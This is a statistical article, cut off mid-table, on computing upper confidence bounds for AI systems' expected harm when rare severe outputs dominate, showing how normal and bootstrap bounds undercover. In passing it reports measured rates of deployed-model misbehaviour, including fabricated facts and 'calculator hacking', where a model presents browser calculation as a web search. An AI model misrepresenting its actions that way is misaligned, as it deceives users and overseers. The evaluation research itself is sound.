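# Upper Confidence Bounds on Harmful AI Behavior When Losses Are Heavy Tailed

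## Harm rates, expected harm and what an upper confidence bound promises

An upper confidence bound on harmful AI behavior is a number that an evaluator computes from a sample of a system's outputs and offers as a ceiling on the system's average harm. Evaluators need such a bound because nobody can read everything a deployed system will write. *Lumos* (2025), a paper on certifying language model systems, describes a typical procedure. The evaluator draws prompts independently from a distribution, runs the system on each, and counts the acceptable responses. From the counts, the evaluator computes a confidence interval, often at the 95% level, for the true probability of an acceptable response.

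Regulators want this sort of evidence but have mostly not said how much harm is too much. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) found no figure for acceptable risk in the main AI rules of the European Union, China or the United States. In aviation, by contrast, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. Levy and Perl propose that an authority set a comparable limit for an AI system, and that statistical tools then compute an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. However, a failure rate doesn't measure how severe the harm is, and the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*).

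### Loss, harm rate and expected harm

The *loss* of an output is a non-negative score for the harm in it, with 0 meaning no harm. An output can be one answer or a whole conversation. In the simplest scheme, the loss is either 0 or 1. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use this scheme in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. A classifier or a human moderator labels each response, and they want to know the probability that the label is 1. This probability is the *harm rate*, and it equals the mean of the 0/1 loss. The harm rate depends on how the outputs are generated. Nazeri and colleagues fix a single prompt and let only the model's random sampling vary, while the *Lumos* procedure varies the prompts, so the two could give quite different harm rates for the same model.

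When the loss can take other values, its mean per output is the *expected harm*. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) also distinguish a loss, which belongs to one data point, from a risk, which summarizes the whole population of losses. The mean is the simplest such summary. Another is the average over the worst few percent of outputs, but the mean has the practical advantage that multiplying it by the number of conversations gives the total expected harm.

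Two models can have the same harm rate but very different expected harm. Suppose models A and B each produce a harmful output once in 100 conversations, so both have a harm rate of 1%. All of A's harmful outputs are insults, with a loss of 1. So are 99% of B's, but the other 1% are working instructions for a serious crime, with a loss of 1,000. A's expected harm is 0.01 per conversation. B's is 0.01 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000), or about 0.11, which is eleven times as much. Roughly nine tenths of B's expected harm comes from one conversation in 10,000. An evaluator can tell the models apart only by scoring severity, and only if the sample includes a conversation in which B gives the crime instructions. About 37% of samples of 10,000 conversations will not include one. An *extreme loss* is a loss like B's 1,000, rare but large enough to account for a sizeable share of the expected harm.

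Some recent evaluations of real models record both how often harm occurs and how severe it is. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a model complies with dangerous requests, how severe its output is when it does, and an expected harm that counts refusals as zero. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) took answers to biorisk prompts that a grader had already labeled unsafe, which a 0/1 score would treat alike, and regraded them on a four-level severity scale. Of the unsafe answers from o3, 42.7% reached moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking.

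How far apart to set the scores is a value judgment that statistics cannot supply. The benchmark *MME-Safety* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10 on which lethal and catastrophic consequences share the top band, 7 to 10, so a catastrophe can weigh at most ten times as much as the mildest harm. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example with a much wider spread, in which a program that reads MRI scans incurs a loss of 100 for missing a stroke and 0.1 for the least serious mistake. Later sections rely on a *severity cap*, written B, which is a number that no loss can exceed and that the evaluator fixes before seeing the data. A 0-to-10 rubric already has a cap, but someone has to argue for one when losses are measured in dollars or lives.

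### What the bound promises

Write μ for the true expected harm and suppose the evaluator has n independent scored outputs. An *upper confidence bound* is a rule that turns the n losses into a number U such that

P(U ≥ μ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the probability of error that the evaluator tolerates, set to 0.05 throughout. All bounds are one-sided because the evaluator only needs to guard against underestimating harm. Most methods compute U by estimating the mean and adding an amount, called the *radius*, to allow for sampling error.

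The probability in the formula refers to the random draw of the sample. The expected harm μ is fixed but unknown, while U changes from one sample to the next. Zollo and colleagues likewise attribute the randomness in their own guarantee to the draw of the data, which may turn out to be unrepresentative. A 95% guarantee therefore means that if many evaluators each drew a fresh sample from the same system and applied the same rule, at least 95% of them would get a value of U at or above μ. The actual share is the rule's *coverage*. A rule with a stated level of 95% has a *coverage failure* if its coverage is lower.

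For example, suppose the loss is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, computes that zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate. At a harm rate of 0.57%, a run of 520 prompts would produce no harmful outputs just 5% of the time. A model with a higher rate could still produce such a run, but with a probability below the 5% risk of error that the evaluator has accepted.

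Once the sample is in, the 0.57% bound either lies above the true harm rate or it doesn't. Assigning a probability to this particular case would require a prior distribution, meaning assumptions about which harm rates were plausible before the test. Reading the bound as a 95% chance that the true rate lies below 0.57% is one of the common fallacies listed in the guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found a 1999 study that presented something close to this fallacy as the correct interpretation.

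The bounds in the following sections also hold only if the outputs are independent and come from the same distribution the system will face in use. No statistical method can correct for test prompts that come from somewhere else. Kaur points out that finding no harm on such prompts places no upper limit on harm in deployment, because the test may almost never sample the harmful cases.

### Too low and too high

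A bound that is too low has very different consequences from one that is too high. If it is too low, the evaluator certifies a system whose expected harm exceeds the limit, and the people who use the system or live alongside it bear the consequences. If it is too high, a system that would have passed fails, and the developer faces more testing or a delay. In manufacturing, *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) expresses the same asymmetry as the ratio of the cost of wrongly accepting a process to the cost of wrongly rejecting it. The suggested ratio is 20 or more for automotive, aerospace and medical parts, and often between 5 and 10 for consumer products.

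Kaur calculates how the required number of test prompts depends on how much worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be an unsafe 1% or an acceptable 0.5%. If deploying the unsafe model would be twice as bad as a needless delay, 138 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to justify deployment. If it would be 100 times as bad, the regulator needs 915 such prompts. With the ratio still at 100 but both candidate harm rates a hundred times smaller, the regulator needs 92,097.

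This is why coverage below 95% counts as a failure here and coverage above 95% does not. But high coverage alone has little value. If no loss can exceed 1,000, an evaluator who always reports 1,000 as the upper bound on expected harm will always be right, but the bound adds nothing to what was already known. The usefulness of a valid bound depends on its *required sample size*, the number of scored outputs an evaluator needs before the method can certify a stated limit. For a 0/1 loss and a run with no harmful output, Kaur's figures give a required sample size of 299 for a limit of 1% and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. A single harmful output in the run increases both numbers.

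### Variance, second moment and heavy tails

The required radius depends on how much losses vary. The *second moment* is the mean of the squared loss. The *variance*, σ², is the second moment minus the squared mean, and its square root σ is the *standard deviation*. For rare harms, the squared mean is tiny compared with the second moment, so the variance and second moment are nearly equal. Squaring also gives extreme losses far more weight, so a loss of 1,000 adds as much to the second moment as a million losses of 1.

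With normal data, the radius is of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n), where log is the natural logarithm. This is called a *sub-Gaussian radius*, and it is the benchmark for everything that follows. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a proof that no estimator of the mean can do essentially better across all distributions with a given variance.

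A loss distribution has a *heavy tail* when extreme losses are much more probable than they would be under a normal or exponential distribution with the same spread. The usual examples are quantities with no upper limit, such as insurance claims. A 0/1 loss can also be extreme in this sense, even though it never exceeds 1, because the size of a loss matters only relative to the standard deviation. If a harmful output has probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so for small p a loss of 1 is about 1/√p standard deviations above the mean. At p = 1/20,000 that is 141 standard deviations, whereas a normal variable is essentially never more than six or seven above its mean.

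Kurtosis measures the same thing in a single number, the mean fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the squared variance. It equals 3 for any normal distribution. For a 0/1 loss it is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, or about 1/p when p is small. This is about 48 at p = 0.02 and nearly 20,000 at p = 1/20,000. Multiplying every loss by a constant leaves kurtosis unchanged, so a rare event poses the same statistical difficulty whether its loss is 1 or 1,000.

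The proof that Lugosi and Mendelson present uses a similarly simple example. It compares a variable that is almost always 0, but equals a constant c with a small probability, with its mirror image, which has −c in place of c. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the probability of c or −c is about 1 in 5,400. Roughly 16% of samples then consist entirely of zeros, and it is impossible to tell from such a sample which of the two distributions produced it.

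### The audit example

One invented case runs through the rest of the sections. An evaluator scores 10,000 conversations with an AI system. Each conversation has, independently of the others,

- a loss of 1,000 with probability 1/20,000,
- a loss of 1 with probability 0.02,
- and otherwise a loss of 0.

The severity cap is B = 1,000, and the harm rate is just over 2%. The expected harm is 0.07, of which 0.05 comes from extreme losses and 0.02 from routine ones. Over a million conversations, the expected total loss is 70,000, and 50 conversations would account for 50,000 of it. The second moment is about 50, almost all of it from the extreme losses, and the standard deviation is about 7.07. Under an exponential distribution with that standard deviation, the probability of a loss above 1,000 would be less than 10⁻⁶¹. The next section discusses whether the harm scores of real systems are this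 lopsided.

The evaluator sees only the sample, and its average is hardly ever near the true average of 0.07. A sample of 10,000 conversations contains 0.5 extreme losses on average, and the probability that it contains none is (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000, or about 61%. In that case it holds roughly 200 losses of 1 and 9,800 zeros, so its average is about 0.02. With exactly one extreme loss, which happens in about 30% of samples, the average is about 0.12, and with two it is about 0.22.

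The most common outcome is a sample with no extreme loss and an average of about 0.02, and later sections use it as their test case. The true mean, 0.07, is three and a half times that average, but nothing in the data indicates this. Any method that returns a bound below 0.07 on samples like this one has coverage of at most about 39%, whatever its nominal level. The sub-Gaussian yardstick gives some idea of the difficulty a valid method faces. With σ = 7.07, σ√(log(1/δ)/n) is about 0.12, which is already larger than the expected harm.

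### What the evaluator must know for each method

Bates and colleagues note that when losses have no upper limit, no useful upper bound on the mean exists without some further restriction. The methods differ mainly in what the evaluator must know or assume beyond the sample.

- The normal approximation adds a multiple of the sample's own standard deviation to its average and needs no outside number, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of very large samples.
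- Exact counting bounds the probability of a harmful output from the binomial distribution, and the evaluator needs a severity cap to convert that into a bound on expected harm.
- Empirical Bernstein bounds combine the variance seen in the sample with a severity cap.
- Betting bounds, which rule out a candidate mean when a gambler betting against it would have grown rich on the data, also need a severity cap.
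- The plain average with Chebyshev's inequality works without a cap if the evaluator can put a ceiling on the variance or the second moment.
- Catoni's estimator, which damps the influence of very large losses, needs the same kind of ceiling.
- Median-of-means splits the sample into blocks and takes the median of the block averages, and its radius again depends on a ceiling on the variance.
- Importance sampling draws harmful outputs more often than the system would produce them, so the evaluator must know by what factor the altered sampling changed each output's probability.
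- Tail extrapolation fits a curve to the largest losses in the sample, and the evaluator must have grounds to believe that the curve continues beyond them.

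## How extreme the harm scores of AI systems are

In the audit example, one conversation in 20,000 accounts for about 70% of the expected harm. Whether harm is this concentrated in real systems depends on how often severe outputs occur and how much worse they are than routine ones. Researchers have measured the frequencies fairly well. They have less evidence on severity, and almost none of it is in units such as money.

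### The tail index

Statisticians describe the heaviness of a tail with a single number, the *tail index*, written ξ. To estimate it, an analyst picks a high threshold u, keeps only the scores above it (the *exceedances*), and looks at how far each one passes u. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, summarizes the theory. Under broad conditions, as u rises, these excesses come to follow the *generalized Pareto distribution*, in which the probability of an excess larger than y is

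(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the size of the excesses and ξ the shape of the tail. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/β), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, the tail stops at a maximum. If ξ is positive, the probability falls only as a power of y. Far out in the tail, doubling y then divides the probability by 4 if ξ = 0.5 and by just 2 if ξ = 1. These two values matter for a bound on the mean because the variance is infinite from ξ = 0.5 upward, and from ξ = 1 upward the mean is infinite too, so there is no finite expected harm to bound.

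The fit uses only the exceedances, so it needs a lot of data. With k exceedances, the standard error of the estimate of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models' indices takes about 1,570 exceedances from each model, or 31,400 prompts per model if the top 5% of scores exceed the threshold. The most common sample in the audit example has about 200 harmful conversations, all with a loss of exactly 1, so no curve fitted to those scores would indicate losses of 1,000.

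### Evidence for heavy tails

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Other language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A 2 is a moderate error, such as the wrong year for a major event, and a 4 is a major fabrication, such as an invented court case. The scores measure how severe the factual errors are, not how much harm they cause.

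Wang fitted five families of curves to the severities of each model's errors. An exponential fitted best for four models, and a stretched exponential or a truncated power law fitted best for the other 17. Wang calls these 17 heavy tailed, meaning that errors become rarer with severity more slowly than under an exponential.

The counts of severe errors support a weaker conclusion. A stretched exponential can fall off faster or slower than an ordinary one, depending on its exponent. Under an ordinary exponential, the fraction of errors that reach the next point of severity would stay constant, and under a heavy tail it would grow. In Wang's counts it shrinks for all 21 models. For Gemma-3-4B, about 21% of the errors rated 2 or more also reach 3, but only 3% of those rated 3 or more reach 4. Few errors score that high, and averaging two judges' ratings makes a 4 harder to get, so the true severities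 may fall off more slowly than the scores do, but the scores themselves look lighter-tailed than an exponential near the top. Wang also accepts that a bounded scale with eight positive values can't show how a tail would continue.

A better-supported finding is that models with nearly the same error rate can differ in how many severe errors they make. Llama-3.1-8B gets 61% of the questions wrong and Qwen3-Next-80B gets 59%, but Llama makes about 9,750 errors of severity 3 or more per million questions, while Qwen makes about 3,250. Wang found significant differences of this kind in 58 pairs of models whose error rates were within five percentage points.

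Wang's leading example is less convincing. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both make errors on 58.6% of questions, but Wang's fitted decay rate is much slower for DeepSeek, so it should make severe errors more often. Yet both models make about 4,260 errors of severity 3 or more per million questions. In the full results, the fit starts at severity 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral, so the two decay rates describe different parts of the scale.

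Wang also tested whether errors on easy questions could predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The prediction was too low by a factor of more than 1.5 for 17 of the 21 models, and it was not too high by that much for any of them. The decay rates on easy and hard questions were similar on average, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. An evaluator who tests mostly on easy prompts could therefore get the shape of the tail about right and still badly underestimate the harm.

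### How a false heavy tail arises

Zhou tested whether the tail index can distinguish two models whose average scores, both overall and in the worst tenth of outputs, are practically the same. Four open-weight models each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead to toxic text. A classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that each completion was toxic. Zhou required in advance that each model have at least 500 scores above the threshold, that the generalized Pareto curve fit, and that the index stay stable when the threshold moved. No pair of models showed a difference that met all these conditions, although several results at first seemed to show a real difference.

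In a small pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition, so by the formula above the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, and chance could easily produce a gap of 0.28. The pilot data had passed the goodness-of-fit test, but that test checks the shape of the curve, not the precision of the estimate.

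The scale of the scores can also produce false readings. On Detoxify's raw probabilities, the four models had indices between 0.91 and 1.21. An index of 1.21 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that never exceeds 1. Detoxify computes its probability s from an internal score ℓ by the formula s = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). When s is small, it nearly equals e^ℓ, so an exponential tail in ℓ looks like a power law in s. That power law can't continue past 1, and the highest scores pile up just below it. Zhou attributes the false readings to this ceiling. Three of the four fits failed the goodness-of-fit test, and when Zhou raised the threshold from the top 5% to the top 1%, the index for Mistral-Nemo fell from 1.21 to −1.01. Zhou then recovered ℓ by applying the logit transform, log(s/(1 − s)). At the top 1%, all four fits passed, with indices between −0.18 and 0.

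Even on the logit scale, the indices of two models seemed to differ by 0.14 when the threshold was at the top 3%, and their confidence intervals didn't overlap. At the four other thresholds Zhou tried, from the top 5% to the top 1%, no pair of models showed such a gap. The index of one of the two models varied with a standard deviation of 0.17 as the threshold moved, so anyone who tries several thresholds has a fair chance of finding a gap at one of them. Wang's results also depend on the threshold. With the default thresholds, larger models tended to have slower decay rates (a rank correlation of −0.56 between size and decay rate), but with a fixed threshold of 1.5 the correlation was +0.84.

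None of this establishes that harm has a light tail. Only one pair of Zhou's models was similar enough for the comparison, and their indices differed by 0.095, just under the 0.10 threshold. Zhou's procedure would detect a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time. The logit also measures the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how much harm the text does. Detoxify gave a fictional murder threat and a rant about a losing football club nearly the same score, above 0.995. It is safer to conclude only that a tail index for AI outputs means little without these checks.

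### How the scale decides the tail

A score on a fixed scale has a maximum, so its tail is bounded. The actual harm can vary much more than the score does. Wang's judges give an invented court case a 4 whether the reader spots it at once or loses a lawsuit over it. How much damage the evaluator assigns to each point can therefore turn a light tail into a heavy one.

How heavy the tail of losses is depends on how much damage each extra point of severity represents. Wang's decay rate b, borrowed from the study of earthquakes, describes a tail in which the share of errors with severity m or more is proportional to 10^(−bm). Measured in points, this is an exponential tail with ξ = 0. Suppose b = 1, which is typical of Wang's fits, and each extra point means ten times as much damage, so that the loss is 10^m. The probability of a loss above x is then proportional to 1/x, a power law with ξ = 1,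 and the expected harm would be infinite if the scale had no upper limit. If each point only doubles the damage, ξ is about 0.3 and even the variance is finite. The model's answers are the same in both cases. On a scale that stops at 4, the largest loss would be 10,000 in the first case and 16 in the second.

The same choice changes the audit example. The table varies only the extreme loss, keeping routine losses at 1 and all the probabilities unchanged. The last column is the sub-Gaussian radius for 10,000 conversations.

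| Extreme loss | Expected harm | Share from extreme losses | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0205 | 2.4% | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 71% | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 50.02 | over 99.9% | 122 |

Extreme losses barely affect the mean when harm is scored on a ten-point rubric, and the mean is easy to estimate. If the evaluator instead measures harm in dollars or number of people affected, extreme losses can account for nearly all of the mean.

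*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and combined several kinds of harm into a score h between 0 and 1. Averaged over the worst 5% of prompts, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama-3.1-405B scored nearly the same, at 0.994 and 0.998. Converting the scores to −log(1 − h), which stretches the region near 1, changed the averages to 5.7 and 8.4. The paper treats both versions as rankings of risk, not measurements of damage, so neither shows how much worse Llama's worst answers are than DeepSeek's.

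### When the judge gets the severity wrong

Both studies relied on automatic scoring, and a judge's mistakes about severity can easily outweigh the true extreme losses. On an agreement measure where 1 is perfect, Wang's model judges reached 0.37 individually and 0.55 when two were averaged, while the average of three human raters reached 0.85. In a manual check of 340 answers that the judges had scored 2, a third deserved 0 or 0.5. In a smaller pilot of 100 answers, the judges caught every answer that a human rated 2.5 or more, but only 18% of the answers they scored that high belonged there.

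In the audit example, suppose a judge mistakenly gives a loss of 1,000 to one harmless conversation in 10,000. This adds 0.1 to the measured expected harm, which is more than the true value of 0.07. If the judge instead scores half of the truly extreme conversations as 1, the measured mean falls to 0.045. A valid upper confidence bound would then cover 0.045 at the stated rate, but wouldn't be guaranteed to cover the true value of 0.07 at that rate. A larger sample doesn't help, because the bound applies to the mean of the judge's scores.

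### Rates in realistic use

The best public figures on how often AI systems misbehave come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. A grading model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from harassment to lying about tools. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same checks on its real traffic to see how well the simulation had predicted its behavior. Across four releases, they analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

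GPT-5.4's measured rates of misbehavior in real traffic ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses. Fabricated facts were the most common at 322, followed by several other kinds of dishonesty. Disallowed sexual content occurred 110 times per 100,000, help with violent wrongdoing 16 times, extremist content 4.6 times and unsafe responses about self-harm 3.7 times. The 20 rates add up to 1.4%. The frequencies in the audit example, a 2% harm rate and an extreme loss in 5 conversations per 100,000, are therefore plausible. But the graders recorded only whether each kind of misbehavior occurred, so the rates don't show whether any of the rare cases was a thousand times worse than a routine one.

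The forecasts were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median multiplicative error of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were around ten times larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, a factor of 21. For extremist content, the forecast was 1.3 and the real rate was 4.6. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

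Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which a confidence bound doesn't account for. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5 with a perfect simulation.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including even one such failure. For events this rare, some researchers estimate the probability of harm separately for each query, as in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). A later section covers this approach.

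### Losses in money

There seem to be no data of adequate quality on the size of actual losses from AI, which would show directly how heavy the tail is. Insurers would be the natural source, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a study of available insurance products, reports no claim frequencies or severities because none of the products that explicitly cover AI had a published loss history. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) takes its monetary scale from neighboring fields, using examples that range from small customer-service disputes to billion-dollar payment outages. These examples show that large losses are possible, but not how often an AI system would cause them.

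Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue from individual cases that the largest losses are growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that had allegedly cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and several families have since brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies. Trout and colleagues conclude that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done about the worst risks. This is a forecast, and a few prominent lawsuits can't show what share of all losses is large.

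Incident databases have more cases but rarely record the damage. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyzed 1,498 incidents from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology tracker that rates severity in ordered grades. The grades rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one is than another, so the tail would again depend on the numbers an analyst assigned to the grades. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings but has no data on what the incidents cost. It also warns that the databases depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies.

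*RiskNet* (2026) finds a clear heavy tail in the number of news reports per incident, across 54,386 AI incidents collected from the news. This number may have little to do with damage, since an embarrassing chatbot answer can get more coverage than a costly error inside a company.

The closest thing to a large set of monetary losses comes from the FBI, which received 22,364 complaints of AI-related crime in 2025, with losses of $893 million (KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026)). Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that, and the FBI thinks the totals may be too low (iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*). The average loss of about $40,000 per complaint could come from thousands of similar losses or from a few enormous ones. The figures also don't include the number of AI outputs behind the crimes, which an evaluator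 would need to calculate expected harm per output.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, allows a numerical measure of the tail only when there is a defensible loss distribution. Otherwise it calls for stress scenarios, in which the evaluator describes a severe but plausible event and asks whether the organization could withstand it. Nobody seems to have published such a distribution for AI harms, so for now evaluators have to argue for how severe the worst outputs are.

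## How normal-approximation bounds understate harm

The most common upper bound on a mean needs nothing beyond the sample. The evaluator calculates the average loss, x̄, and the sample standard deviation, s, and reports

U = x̄ + 1.645 × s/√n.

A standard normal variable is below 1.645 with probability 95%. The factor s/√n is the *standard error*, an estimate of how far the average of n losses typically falls from the true mean. In the most common sample of the audit example, the average is 0.02 and the formula gives 0.022, which is less than a third of the true expected harm.

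### What the central limit theorem guarantees

The central limit theorem justifies the formula's 95% level. If the losses are independent draws from one distribution with finite variance, the distribution of (x̄ − μ)/(σ/√n) approaches the standard normal as n grows, and replacing σ with s doesn't change the limit. The coverage of U therefore approaches 95% for every such distribution.

The theorem doesn't give the coverage at any particular n. Suppose the extreme loss in the audit example were 50,000 with a probability of one in a million. The expected harm would still be 0.07, but 99% of samples of 10,000 conversations would contain no extreme loss, so the coverage would be about 1%. For any given sample size, a rare enough and large enough extreme loss can reduce the coverage in this way. The next section proves that no method avoids the problem without an outside assumption.

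The Berry-Esseen theorem does apply at a fixed n. For every x,

|P((x̄ − μ)/(σ/√n) ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ C × E|X − μ|³ / (σ³√n),

where X is a single loss, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x, and C is a constant that can be set to 0.48. The ratio E|X − μ|³/σ³ is closely related to the *skewness*, γ, which is the same ratio without the absolute value. When one long right tail dominates, the two are practically equal. Skewness is 0 for a normal distribution, 2 for an exponential one and about 141 for the audit example.

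With 10,000 conversations, the right-hand side is 0.68, so the normal approximation could be off by as much as 68 percentage points. Lowering that limit to one point would take about 46 million conversations.

Berry-Esseen also assumes that the evaluator knows σ. *A More Robust t-Test* (Müller, 2020) cites a bound by Bentkus and Götze for the realistic case, where the evaluator uses the sample standard deviation s instead. One of the bound's two terms is a constant times the share of the variance that comes from losses more than σ√n away from the mean. In the audit example, σ√n is 707, so losses of 1,000 are past that distance, and they account for 99.96% of the variance. Both bounds describe the worst case, so the actual error could be much smaller. In the audit example, the actual error is easy to calculate directly.

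### Low averages come with low standard deviations

A sample that misses the extreme losses underestimates both the average and the standard deviation, because those losses supply nearly all of the variance. The evaluator therefore adds the smallest radius when the average is lowest. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) explains that in data with a long right tail, the sample average and standard deviation are positively correlated, and the correlation doesn't weaken as the sample grows.

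In the audit example, a sample with no extreme loss has a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with a true σ of 7.07. The radius is 1.645 × 0.14/100, or 0.0023, which gives the bound of 0.022. To reach 0.07, the bound would have to be about 36 standard errors above the sample mean. Chance variation in the number of routine losses can't raise the bound to 0.07 either, since the sample would need more than 600 of them and the expected number is 200.

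A single extreme loss raises the standard deviation to 10 and the bound to 0.28. The bound therefore exceeds the true mean exactly when the sample contains at least one extreme loss, and its coverage is 39%.

The bound is too low because the estimated standard deviation is too small. An evaluator who knew that σ was 7.07 would add 0.116 to the average of 0.02 and report a bound of 0.136, which is high enough.

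### Coverage as the sample grows

More data helps, but slowly and not steadily. Suppose a sample of n conversations contains k extreme losses. They add 1,000k/n to the average and about 1.645 × 1,000√k/n to the radius. Routine losses contribute about 0.02, so the extreme ones have to supply the other 0.05, which happens when

k + 1.645√k ≥ n/20,000.

The right-hand side is the expected number of extreme losses. The table gives the smallest k that is enough and the probability of at least k extreme losses.

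| Conversations | Expected extreme losses | Extreme losses needed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 39.3% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 2.5 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 60,000 | 3 | 2 | 80.1% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 87.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 40 | 93.5% |

Increasing the sample from 50,000 to 60,000 conversations makes coverage worse. With 50,000 conversations, a sample containing one extreme loss gives a bound of 0.073. With 60,000, that loss adds less to the average and the bound drops to 0.064, so samples with one extreme loss now give bounds below the true mean, as samples with none already did.

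Hesterberg gives an approximation for the error when samples are large. The probability that the upper bound falls below the true mean exceeds its nominal value by about

(γ/(6√n)) × (2z² + 1) × φ(z),

where φ is the standard normal density and z is 1.645 for a 95% bound. This works out to 0.11γ/√n. For a million conversations it predicts a coverage of 93.4%, very close to the exact figure. For 10,000 it predicts 79%, twice the true coverage, so the correction is itself far too optimistic when a sample contains few extreme losses or none. By the same formula, an evaluator would need nearly 10 million conversations to bring the coverage of the audit example up to 94.5%.

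Hesterberg also applied the formula to exponential data, which are only mildly skewed by comparison. Getting each end of a two-sided 95% interval to miss between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time takes about 5,000 observations, whereas textbooks often recommend 30.

Some sample-size rules account for skewness. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, reports one that requires n to be at least (5.66γ)², where γ is the skewness, for a two-sided 95% interval to have at least 94% coverage. For some online shopping data, this meant 114,000 observations. The audit example would need about 640,000, and even then the one-sided bound would have only about 93% coverage, because it can't offset extra misses at one end with fewer at the other, as a two-sided interval can.

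More seriously, the evaluator has to estimate γ from the sample. The most common sample in the audit example has a skewness of about 6.9, all of it from routine losses. At that skewness, the rule requires about 1,500 conversations, so the evaluator, who has 10,000, would conclude that the normal approximation is safe.

### Student's t and the bootstrap

Student's t replaces 1.645 with a somewhat larger number to account for the uncertainty in s when the data are normal. With 10,000 observations, the two numbers agree to three decimal places, so the bound is still 0.022.

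The *bootstrap* treats the sample as if it were the population instead of assuming a normal curve. It draws n losses from the sample with replacement, averages them, and repeats this thousands of times. The simplest version uses the 95th percentile of these averages as the upper bound, and a refinement called BCa adjusts which percentile to use. Neither can produce a bound above the largest loss in the sample, which Owen notes limits the coverage of BCa when samples are small. In the audit example, resampling 200 ones and 9,800 zeros can only produce ones and zeros, and the bound is again about 0.022.

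The *bootstrap t* is better. For each resample, it measures the distance between the resample's average and the original average in units of the resample's own standard error. The spread of these distances then replaces the 1.645. This corrects for much of the skewness visible in the data. On exponential data, Hesterberg found that about 100 observations gave the same accuracy as about 4,800 with Student's t.

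The bootstrap t can't correct for skewness that doesn't appear in the sample. With no extreme loss in the sample, it also gives a bound of about 0.022. With exactly one, about 37% of the resamples leave it out. Those resamples have a tiny standard error, so their averages look extremely far from the original average when measured in standard errors. The resulting bound is above 7, a hundred times the true mean. Owen gives the same explanation for why bootstrap t intervals are often so long.

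Müller tested these methods on several skewed distributions, using 20,000 simulated samples for each. The table converts some of the error rates into the coverage of two-sided 95% intervals. The Pareto distribution has a tail index of 0.4, so its variance is finite but its skewness is not. The mixture draws 95% of its values from a narrow normal distribution and 5% from a lognormal one, whose values have normally distributed logarithms.

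| Distribution | n | Student's t | Bootstrap t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 50 | 90.0% | 93.1% |
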